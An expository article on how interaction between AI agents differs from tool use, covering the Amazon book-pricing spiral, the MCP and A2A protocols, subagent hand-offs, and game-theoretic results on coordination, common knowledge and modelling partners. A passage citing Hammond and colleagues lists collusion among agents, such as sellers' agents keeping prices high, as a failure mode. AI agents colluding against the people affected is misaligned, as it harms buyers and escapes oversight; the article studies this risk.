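# How interaction between AI agents differs from tool use

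## How another agent differs from a tool

An AI agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes what happens and chooses again. Most of today's agents are large language models connected to software that lets them search, run programs, edit files or send messages. Much of their work requires only tools, such as a calculator, a database or a weather service, which take a request and return a result. Increasingly, though, they interact with other agents, either AI systems or people, that have their own goals and information. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have long studied what changes when decision-makers affect one another, under names such as strategic interaction and multi-agent systems. Such interaction can cause trouble even between very simple programs, as it did on Amazon in 2011.

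In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54 and new ones at $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the book's Amazon page over the next few days and worked out how the two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of nearly 27%.

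Neither rule is foolish by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He supposed that bordeebook owned none, hoped its much longer record of good reviews would attract buyers anyway, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere if an order came in. These motives are guesses, but the multipliers come from a pattern that held for a week. Against a rival whose price stayed at $100, profnath's program would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Together, the two rules have no stable price above zero, because profnath's price p and bordeebook's price q would have to satisfy both p = 0.9983q and q = 1.270589p, which implies p = 1.268p. Starting from $134.97, the spiral takes 51 rounds to pass $23 million.

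The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97, presumably because a person had noticed. A ceiling on either price would have stopped the spiral much earlier, and Eisen remarked that neither program had one. But to see why a ceiling mattered, a programmer had to consider how the other seller's program would respond to his own, which isn't necessary with a tool like a calculator.

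### What a tool call takes for granted

A tool call is a request, with a defined input and output, to something that has no goals of its own in the exchange. For example, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that formally states the inputs the tool accepts. If the server also publishes a schema for a tool's outputs, the results must conform to it. The agent sends a name and some arguments and receives either a result or an error message that helps it correct the request and try again. The protocol allows the list of tools to change over time, but not as a side effect of the agent's other requests. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions, so each request stands alone and any copy of the server can answer it. If a tool has to keep track of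 something, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the agent passes back with its next call.

An agent using a tool relies on it to respond consistently. A database may hold new rows tomorrow, but the same query will still mean the same thing. Even an unreliable tool is stable in this sense, because the caller can measure its error rate over a hundred calls and expect the same rate on the next one. Another agent can also learn from a hundred exchanges and adjust its behavior to the caller. For example, a supplier's agent that has seen a buyer accept ninety-nine high quotes has a reason to quote high again.

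The caller also counts on the tool having no goals, as when a scanner reads fault codes from a car. A parts supplier's agent, by contrast, has a stake in the price it quotes, so the buyer has to judge how much of the quote is information and how much is negotiation.

A tool has no model of its caller. A calculator returns the same sum regardless of who asks or why. Another agent may form a view of who is asking and why, including what the asker expects from it. The asker's best action then depends on what the other agent expects, which depends in turn on what that agent thinks the asker expects. The usual term for this is mutual modelling, and it has no counterpart in tool use.

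Another agent can also adapt. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt how they act. When two such agents interact, each is part of the other's feedback, so each is trying to learn about something that changes as it learns. The Amazon programs affected each other without learning or having a model of each other, because each set its price partly in response to the other's.

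A tool ordinarily works for whoever calls it, but another agent may answer to a different principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts). It may also be following instructions that the caller cannot read.

Real tools do not always live up to these assumptions. A search service can favour its owner's products, and the Model Context Protocol requires an agent's software to distrust notes describing a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. Agents can also be more like tools than the word "agent" suggests. The language model inside an agent usually stays the same from one call to the next, while its context changes. The context is the running record of instructions, messages and results that the model reads before each step. If a developer clears it, the agent responds to its partner as if they had never interacted. How far the five assumptions fail therefore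 depends a good deal on the agent's setup, and developers make use of this.

### Subagents

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one task and return a result. It falls between a tool and an independent partner. Like a tool, it serves the same principal as its caller, has no history from before the task, usually isn't used again afterward, and has no goal except the one in its instructions. But it has to interpret those instructions, and it may guess where they leave something out.

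Most multi-agent systems in commercial use stay close to this arrangement. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that by the middle of 2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The exceptions were mainly coding products, in which one agent starts several workers and gives each a part of the job. Some customer-service systems also had a router that passed a query to a specialist. The router typically handed off the query once, with all of the original context, and often only one agent was active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

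A hand-off in ordinary prose leaves more for the receiving agent to assume. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel nearby. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, but the summary doesn't name a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose a form with a field for each of these facts, so that the booking agent stops and asks when it finds the fields empty.

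The form works by making the subagent more like a tool, but Reid and colleagues note that tightly scoped agents lose some of the flexibility to solve problems that was the reason for using an agent.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently insofar as they can treat each other as tool calls, with a prompt going in and a response or a finished piece of work coming out. They struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own and "no clear hierarchy between them". The evidence comes from one developer's tests of its own Claude models, in which groups of agents shared code, pooled facts or followed incompatible instructions. Still, it fits what Reid and colleagues heard from companies, which were building hand-offs and avoiding systems of peers. A parent agent can decide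 how to divide the work, whose version counts and when to stop, whereas peers have to settle these questions between themselves.

### What a message format settles

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a separate standard for agents that interact as peers. Google published it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and the foundation now hosts it alongside MCP. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect the assistant on its phones with the agents inside individual apps.

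A2A's own comparison of the two standards recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and illustrates the choice with a car repair shop. The mechanic agent uses MCP to read fault codes and raise the lift. It uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether a part is in stock, and the shop's manager agent uses A2A to ask the customer how long the car has been leaking.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes four basic objects in the stable version. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identity and a history. Messages carry text, files or data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. A task can be submitted, working, or waiting for input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The designers assumed that the remote agent is opaque, so its client sees the card, the task's identity and the task's states,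 but not the agent's tools, memory, underlying model or plan.

The MCP and A2A message formats have become more alike. An MCP tool can now pause partway through to request missing information, and an optional extension handles long-running tasks. A2A's developers acknowledge that an agent could offer a well-defined skill as a tool. The message format is therefore a poor guide to whether the system on the other end has goals and adapts.

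The format also doesn't settle the difficulties that come with goals and adaptation. The completed state records that the remote agent considers the job done, but the result may not be what the client wanted. A signed agent card proves who issued it, but not whether the agent is any good. A quotation from the parts supplier can arrive intact even if a lower price was available. The Amazon sellers' programs had no communication problem, since each read the other's price correctly to the cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by several dozen researchers, describes two further problems that remain even among agents that want the same thing. Agents have to recognise when they need to coordinate and on what, which may not be obvious in a new situation. They also have to connect the same words to the same actions, which is harder if their developers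 gave them different tools.

### Policies, best responses and equilibria

Game theory has exact terms for what the sellers lacked. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history of observations, such as "list at 0.9983 times the rival's latest price." A best response is the policy that gives an agent the best outcome, given the other agents' policies. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

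The smallest useful example is two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. Each keeps to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
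| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one driver keeps left, the other does best to keep left too, and the same holds for right, so both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. Suppose the first driver believes that the other will keep left with probability p. Keeping left then avoids a collision with probability p and keeping right avoids one with probability 1 − p, so left is better whenever p is above one half. If the obstacle were a machine on rails, the driver could get p from its past record, but another driver is making the same calculation about him. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. They collide half the time, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because left and right are equally good against a driver who chooses by coin toss.

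An equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and when there are two good ones, a driver still has to work out which to play. This is called the problem of equilibrium selection. People mostly solve it with a convention, which is one of several equally workable ways of acting together and works only if everyone follows it.

Hammond and colleagues tested a clash of conventions on GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. They trained one copy on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. The result was nearly inevitable because the two rules contradict each other, and it is weak evidence of how often such clashes will occur in practice. But it is a clear example of two agents failing together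 even though each has learned a rule that works well in its own country.

The booksellers' position was worse. Profnath and bordeebook would each have done better against the other's program with almost any rule that stopped at a price somebody might pay. Each owner had chosen a rule that made sense in a fixed market but wasn't a best response to the other's rule.

### Goals, owners and kinds of failure

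The two drivers want the same thing, so being able to talk nearly solves their problem. If one announces "left", he has no reason to lie, and the other has no reason not to pass on the left too. Suppose instead that passing on the left gives 2 to the first driver and 1 to the second, and passing on the right gives the reverse. Both still want to avoid a collision, but each wants to be the one who announces the side, and each gains by persuading the other that he himself cannot change sides. Most dealings between people involve a similar mix of shared and conflicting interests, and Hammond and colleagues expect the same of dealings between agents that faithfully serve different users.

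Another agent is in one respect easier to prepare for when its goals are completely opposed. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A designer can therefore build a strong chess program without knowing whom it will play. This guarantee doesn't extend to shared or overlapping goals, where a policy that works well with some agents can fail with others. Driving on the left, for example, is safe only where other drivers do the same.

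Ownership is a separate matter from goals. Two self-driving cars from rival companies both want to avoid a crash, while two agents of one company may have received instructions that cannot both be carried out. What ownership decides is who can put things right. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs every agent. It can rewrite their instructions, impose forms for hand-offs and shut any of them down.
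- Several organisations have agreed on common rules, as on a trading platform. Each controls only its own agents, and their incentives may diverge.
- Agents meet in the open, with no common authority. Each party must verify what it can and otherwise assume distrust.

An organisation can move from the first situation to one of the others without noticing. If a customer starts using his own agent to talk to a company's chatbot, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern. Reid and colleagues also argue that failures of interaction cannot be reduced to failures of individual agents, so checking the agents one at a time is not enough. The case of the flies book partly supports their argument. Either seller could have prevented the spiral, but an inspector who tested either program against a fixed price would have passed it.

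Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and how others want them to behave. Miscoordination is failure to act together despite having the same goal. Conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. It includes any outcome that could have been improved for one party without making another worse off, so the term covers an overfished lake as well as a war. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers keep prices high together. The survey also lists seven conditions that can lead to failures whatever the agents' incentives, including private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making a promise that others will believe.

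The booksellers' case fits the labels of collusion and conflict only loosely. The rising prices resembled collusion, but neither seller profited. The case counts as conflict under the broad definition, because both sellers would have been better off with prices that a buyer might pay. But neither program was any good at serving its owner's interest, and the feedback loop explains more than calling it conflict does.

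Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with what people want and more capable agents may make things worse.

Theorems show which difficulties would remain even for agents that reason perfectly. Experiments with games, ordinary work and human partners measure how actual agents cope, and logs and incident reports record what has happened outside the laboratory.

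## Theory of two agents with one shared goal

Two agents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to mislead or exploit each other. They can still fail, because each sees only part of the situation and has to act without knowing what the other has seen. A game about a tiger shows how much this can hurt their results. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted the game from a well-known puzzle for one agent.

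### Two agents and a tiger

Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure behind the other, with equal chances. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. They share every payoff:

| What the two agents do | Shared payoff |
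|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |
| Both listen | −2 |

Suppose both agents have listened once and each opens the door away from the sound it heard. Both are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. In the remaining 25.5% of cases, they open different doors. The expected payoff is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2, excluding the penalty for listening. Nearly all of the loss comes from the cases in which they open different doors.

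If the agents can compare what they heard, they never choose different actions. Their signals agree 74.5% of the time, and they then open the right door in about 97% of cases. When the signals disagree, they cancel out, and the agents listen again, which lowers their reward by 2. The expected value of this strategy is about 12.8 even if the game ends after the second listen, and about 17.2 if they keep listening until their signals agree.

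If two agents can't talk and have each heard one signal, they do better to listen again than to open a door. Even if only one of them opens a door while the other listens, they can expect 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5, against −2 for listening again. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the best plan for a game of four steps. Both agents listen three times, and each then opens a door only if all three of its own signals matched. With the payoffs above, that plan earns about 4.8 in total. An otherwise identical pair that pools its signals and opens whenever they agree can expect about 22.6 over the same four steps, partly because the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and there is time to win twice.

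### Planning around what the other has seen

The tiger game is a small example of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. For two agents, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

- a set S of states, such as "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right"
- a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂
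- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) that state s turns into s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂
- one reward R(s, a₁, a₂), which both agents share
- a set of observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and the probability O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′) that the first agent observes o₁ and the second o₂
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

Agent i's policy δᵢ can use only the history of its own observations. The task is to find the pair (δ₁, δ₂) with the highest expected total reward over the T steps. If one agent received both observations and chose both actions, the problem would be a POMDP, the standard model of a single agent with partial information.

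Splitting the observations between two agents makes planning much harder. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, first presented in 2000) studied the problem of deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given expected reward when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The one-agent version was already known to be PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The researchers proved that the two-agent version is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, although finding a solution may take far longer. No polynomial-time method can solve every case of the two-agent problem. In the worst case, exact methods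 for one agent take exponential time, and those for two most likely take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

The reason is that an agent in a pair has to keep track of more. An agent listening alone can forget the order of the sounds it heard and remember only the probability that the tiger is on the left. In a pair, that probability isn't enough, because the best action also depends on which door the partner is about to open, and the partner will decide that from sounds the first agent never heard. Nair and colleagues show that if the partner's policy is fixed, an agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem whose hidden state includes everything the partner has observed. The number of possible histories multiplies with every step. The planner also has to choose the partner's policy, so that policy isn't fixed.

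Even in the tiger game, the number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Over four steps, an agent can have any of 15 histories, from having heard nothing to having heard three sounds. It can take any of three actions after each history, so it has 3¹⁵ policies, or about 14 million, and the two agents have about 206 trillion combinations of policies. A fifth step raises that to nearly 4 × 10²⁹.

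Bernstein and colleagues' proof works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. It starts with a known NEXP-complete puzzle: deciding whether square tiles of certain types can cover a huge grid when only some types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent then names a tile for its square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed side by side. The corner square must get a particular tile. The agents receive 0 if their answers pass and −1 if they fail. An agent that saw both squares would only need two tiles that fit together. Two agents that see one square each can be sure of passing only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the entire grid, because either might be shown any square.

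Communication can remove this difficulty, depending on how much time or money it takes. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) points out that a shared channel lets two agents combine their partial views, which reduces the problem to that of one planner who sees everything both of them see. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst case unchanged in every class of problem they studied. The two findings are compatible, because agents are effectively one agent only if they can share every observation immediately and for free. If a message takes time or money, the agents also have to plan when to send one, and in the worst case messages take too much of either to be useful, so the problem is as hard as it was without communication.

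### Why confirmations never run out

Agents that do talk face another problem if messages can get lost. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define a fact as common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

A puzzle about muddy children shows why it matters what each agent knows about the other's knowledge. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both answer no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time.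 Without the announcement, they would have kept answering no forever. Alice knew that someone was muddy, but she didn't know that Bob knew it, because her own forehead might have been clean. It wouldn't have helped if the father had told each child the same thing in private.

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but he won't attack until he knows the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but he can't be sure it arrived, and he knows the first general won't attack without it.

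Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. Since neither general may attack alone, the other has to attack even if that message never reaches him. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a smaller number would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Zero messages can't be enough either, because the second general would never have heard of the plan. So no number of messages is enough, even if every messenger arrives safely.

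Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if any message may fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without messages. A clock that everyone can see still makes the time common knowledge. They also prove that an attack certain to be simultaneous requires common knowledge of the attack, so the only safe protocol is one under which nobody ever attacks.

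### Near-certainty

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) tests whether two players need certainty, by modelling the problem as a game with payoffs and a small probability that any message is lost. Only one player learns which of two games they are playing, and even a long exchange of messages leaves them in a very different position from players with common knowledge.

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells the game with the two generals. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared. If it is, messages and confirmations go back and forth automatically until one fails to arrive. A joint attack on an unprepared enemy gives each general 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, loses M, and one who stays in camp gets 0. Suppose M is 10, 1% of messages fail to arrive, and the enemy is prepared 10% of the time.

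A second general who has received nothing believes with about 92% probability that the enemy is prepared, so he stays in camp. If the first general has sent his message and heard nothing back, either his message was lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply was lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case his colleague will stay in camp. Attacking would be a bet at roughly even odds to win 1 or lose 10, so he stays in camp too. The same reasoning applies to a second general whose confirmation has gone unanswered, and to each further confirmation after that. Neither general attacks, even after a hundred messages, when both are sure that the enemy is unprepared.

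In this version, a general who stays in camp loses nothing when his colleague attacks alone, so the two do not quite share a goal. Morris and Shin also consider identical payoffs, where each general loses 10 if only one attacks. The first general then has to worry about abandoning his colleague as well as being abandoned. Attacking is better for him whenever he thinks the other will attack with a probability above 10/21, or about 47.6%. With no confirmation, he puts that probability at about 49.7%, so he attacks. In one equilibrium, the first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks if he has received at least one message. This plan fails only in the 1% of cases in which the first message is lost. A little doubt therefore no longer rules out a coordinated attack when the generals' interests are identical, but both staying in camp is also an equilibrium, so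 they still need to expect the better one.

Shared confidence can be enough for coordination even with the original payoffs. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with probability. A fact is common p-belief when everyone's confidence in it is at least p, everyone is at least that confident that the others share this confidence, and so on without end. Morris and Shin explain that if each agent strictly prefers to keep to an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, the equilibrium still holds when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. In the generals' case, p has to be at least 10/11, or about 91%.

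The generals can reach a high common p-belief by sending fewer messages. Suppose the first general sends one message and the rules allow no reply. Once it arrives, the second general is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and the first is 99% sure that his colleague knows. That is common 0.99-belief, and both attack. With automatic confirmations, common p-belief never reaches one half, because one general is always waiting for a reply and can't tell whether his own message or the reply was lost. Each confirmation adds a level of knowledge without making the generals more confident of each other. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* describes another remedy, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. This restores coordination if messages seldom fail.

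### Conventions and focal points

Agents that communicate perfectly, or don't need to communicate, may still have several good plans to choose from. Much of the work on Dec-POMDPs avoids this problem. Nair and colleagues assume that one planner works out both policies beforehand and gives each agent its own. They note that the agents then never have to choose among several solutions. Their algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the other's fixed, and stops when changing either policy alone no longer helps. The result is an equilibrium, though not always the best one. Two agents built by separate developers have no such planner, so they face the same problem as the drivers on the narrow road, for whom left and right are equally good.

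In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how people coordinate without a planner. On his account, a convention lasts because almost everyone follows it, expects others to follow it and prefers to follow it as long as others do, and all of this is common knowledge. Lewis was mainly interested in language, in which a word can mean anything as long as speakers and listeners agree on it.

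People usually set up conventions without sending messages over an unreliable channel, so they may be able to get the kind of knowledge that the generals could not. Halpern and Moses, following earlier work by Clark and Marshall, describe two other ways to get it. One is belonging to a community, as when every licensed driver knows what a red light means. The other is being present together at a public event, like the children listening to their father. A designer can imitate the first way by building the same rules into every agent before it enters the system.

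Strangers without an established convention can sometimes coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them for reasons outside the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not been able to agree on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Meeting at noon has the same payoff as meeting at 3:40, so a focal point depends on what the two people have in common, such as habits, culture or city.

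Language models also look for focal points. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro could use a light to tell its partner whether an animal was a cat or a dog, for a possible 10 points, or remove a wall for a guaranteed 5. The model reasoned that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, then suggested that "on", as an action, would normally go with the first option, the cat, and "off" with the dog. That is a reasonable guess about a partner trained on similar text, but it works only if the partner makes the same guess.

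Training can make the problem worse. In self-play, an agent practises only with copies of itself. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents settle on specialised, arbitrary conventions that earn high scores together but fail with other partners. Some training methods are designed to avoid this, for example by discouraging choices that depend on arbitrary labels.

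### What the theorems imply for ordinary tasks

Bernstein and colleagues' theorem rules out a method that is both exact and fast for every Dec-POMDP. Particular tasks can still be easier, because most do not resemble the proof's example of two suspects answering questions about an enormous grid. Koops, Junges and Jansen note in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) that finding a nearly optimal plan is also NEXP-hard in the worst case. Yet on a standard test problem about pushing boxes, their program found plans for up to 100 steps that scored within 1% of an upper bound on the best possible score. It did so partly by considering only policies that depend on each agent's last few observations, which in many problems contain most of the relevant information.

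Other kinds of structure also make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of shared-goal problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves that when agents share information in certain ways, a planner can find a nearly optimal team plan in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Two agents that edit the same document and can both read all of it are much closer to these easier cases than to the hardest one.

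In practice, agents can still do badly on a problem that is easy in this sense. The theorems assume a planner that knows every probability and payoff in advance, but agents doing ordinary work have to guess many of them. Two agents that share a document may also fail to read it, or may read it at different times.

The coordinated attack theorem, by contrast, applies to simple tasks as much as to complicated ones, and greater intelligence doesn't help the generals. But it rules out only certainty of coordination, and how much that matters depends on how much an agent loses by acting alone. In Morris and Shin's game with a single message, the first general should attack if the chance of the message going missing is below 1/(M + 1), where M is the loss from attacking alone divided by the gain from success. If the loss is ten times the gain, a channel that drops 9% of messages is good enough.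 If it is a thousand times the gain, as it might be when one agent makes an irreversible payment for goods that the other never ships, the channel can drop no more than about one message in a thousand.

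## Theory of agents that predict and learn from each other

A planner that writes the policies of both agents doesn't have to predict what either will do, but agents from separate developers have to predict each other. Neither prediction can come first, because each depends on the other. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins show the same side, and loses 1 to him if they differ. She should show heads if she expects him to show heads. But his choice depends on what he expects her to show, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him, and so on.

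If each of two programs predicts the other by running it, neither ever finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by asking what the opponent expects him to think.

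### Stopping after a few steps

Level-k models end the regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* introduces such a model for people who act at the same time and so must guess each other's choice.

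Suppose that level-0 players of matching pennies always show heads. The higher levels then choose as follows:

| Level | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

From level 4 the pattern repeats. A level-2 matcher beats a level-1 mismatcher, since both show tails. She loses to a level-3 mismatcher, who has thought one step further, but also to a level-0 mismatcher, who hasn't thought about her at all. Each further level requires computing only one more best response, but the method is reliable only if the player correctly guesses both the level-0 rule and the opponent's level.

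The economist John Harsanyi took a different approach in 1967. He gave each player a type, which includes everything private that bears on the player's choice, including payoffs, information and beliefs about the other players' types. A player then needs only a probability for each type the opponent might have. A car dealer, for example, might put 70% on a buyer who knows about the worn gearbox and 30% on one who doesn't, where each buyer's type includes a guess about what the dealer knows. Types still refer to other types without end, but a single well-defined object now contains the whole regress. Somebody has to supply the list of types and their probabilities, and game theorists usually assume that all players start from the same probabilities. The list can also be too large for a computer to handle. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011, first published in 2005) point out in *A Framework for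 Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that there are more types than computer programs, which means many types match no program.

### Making the partner part of the state

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi used types to build a planning method for a single agent, the interactive POMDP. A state in an ordinary POMDP describes only the agent's surroundings, while a state in an interactive POMDP also includes a model of the other agent. Some models describe simple habits, such as choosing every action equally often. Others attribute beliefs and preferences to that agent and assume that it acts rationally on them.

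Their version of the tiger game shows what the second part adds. Each agent gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's and loses 1 for listening, whatever the other agent does. But whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Suppose an agent hears two growls from the left. If nobody opened a door in between, the tiger is on the left with a probability of about 97%. If the partner did open one, the first growl gives no information about where the tiger is now, and the probability is only 85%. With one step left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if the probability is above 90%, so the best action depends on whether the partner opened a door. The agent can judge whether it did from the creak of a door, which the agent hears correctly 90% of the time, and from its model of what the partner had heard and wanted.

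After acting and observing, the agent revises its probability for every pair of a state s′ and a partner model m′:

new probability of (s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(a₂ | m) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · O₁(o₁ | s′, a₁, a₂) · O₂(o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂)

The old belief is b, the agent's own action and observation are a₁ and o₁, and the partner's are a₂ and o₂. The sum runs over the old states, old models, partner actions and partner observations that lead to s′ and m′. For each partner it might have, the agent works out what that partner would do, what would happen, what the partner would then observe and how the partner's beliefs would change.

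An agent can treat its partner as noise instead of modeling it, for example by assuming that each door opens by itself 10% of the time. It keeps using that 10% however long the two interact. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an agent with an explicit model of its partner does at least as well, and usually better. They assume that agents can neither see nor directly alter each other's beliefs, which rules out agents that read each other's code.

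The heavy computation comes from nesting: a level-1 agent models partners that don't model it, a level-2 agent models level-1 partners, and so on. If the agent considers M models at each level, solving the problem at level l takes on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Each of these is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, and no program can solve them all over an infinite horizon. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three difficulties: the space of beliefs can be infinite, the number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon, and nesting makes both worse. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the belief-space difficulty by tracking a random sample of states and models instead of all of them. They also plan ahead only for a sample of likely observations, which substantially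 reduces the policy difficulty but doesn't remove it.

An agent that reasons to a finite depth can meet an opponent that reasons one level deeper, however much computation the agent has. It can't fix this by modelling the opponent completely, because a complete model would have to include the opponent's model of the agent itself.

### A grain of truth

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from experience instead of guessing each other's depth of reasoning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about the opponent's strategy, revise them by Bayes' rule and always play the best response to their current beliefs. The players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning some positive probability, however small, on the strategy the opponent really uses. Their play then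 comes arbitrarily close to an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

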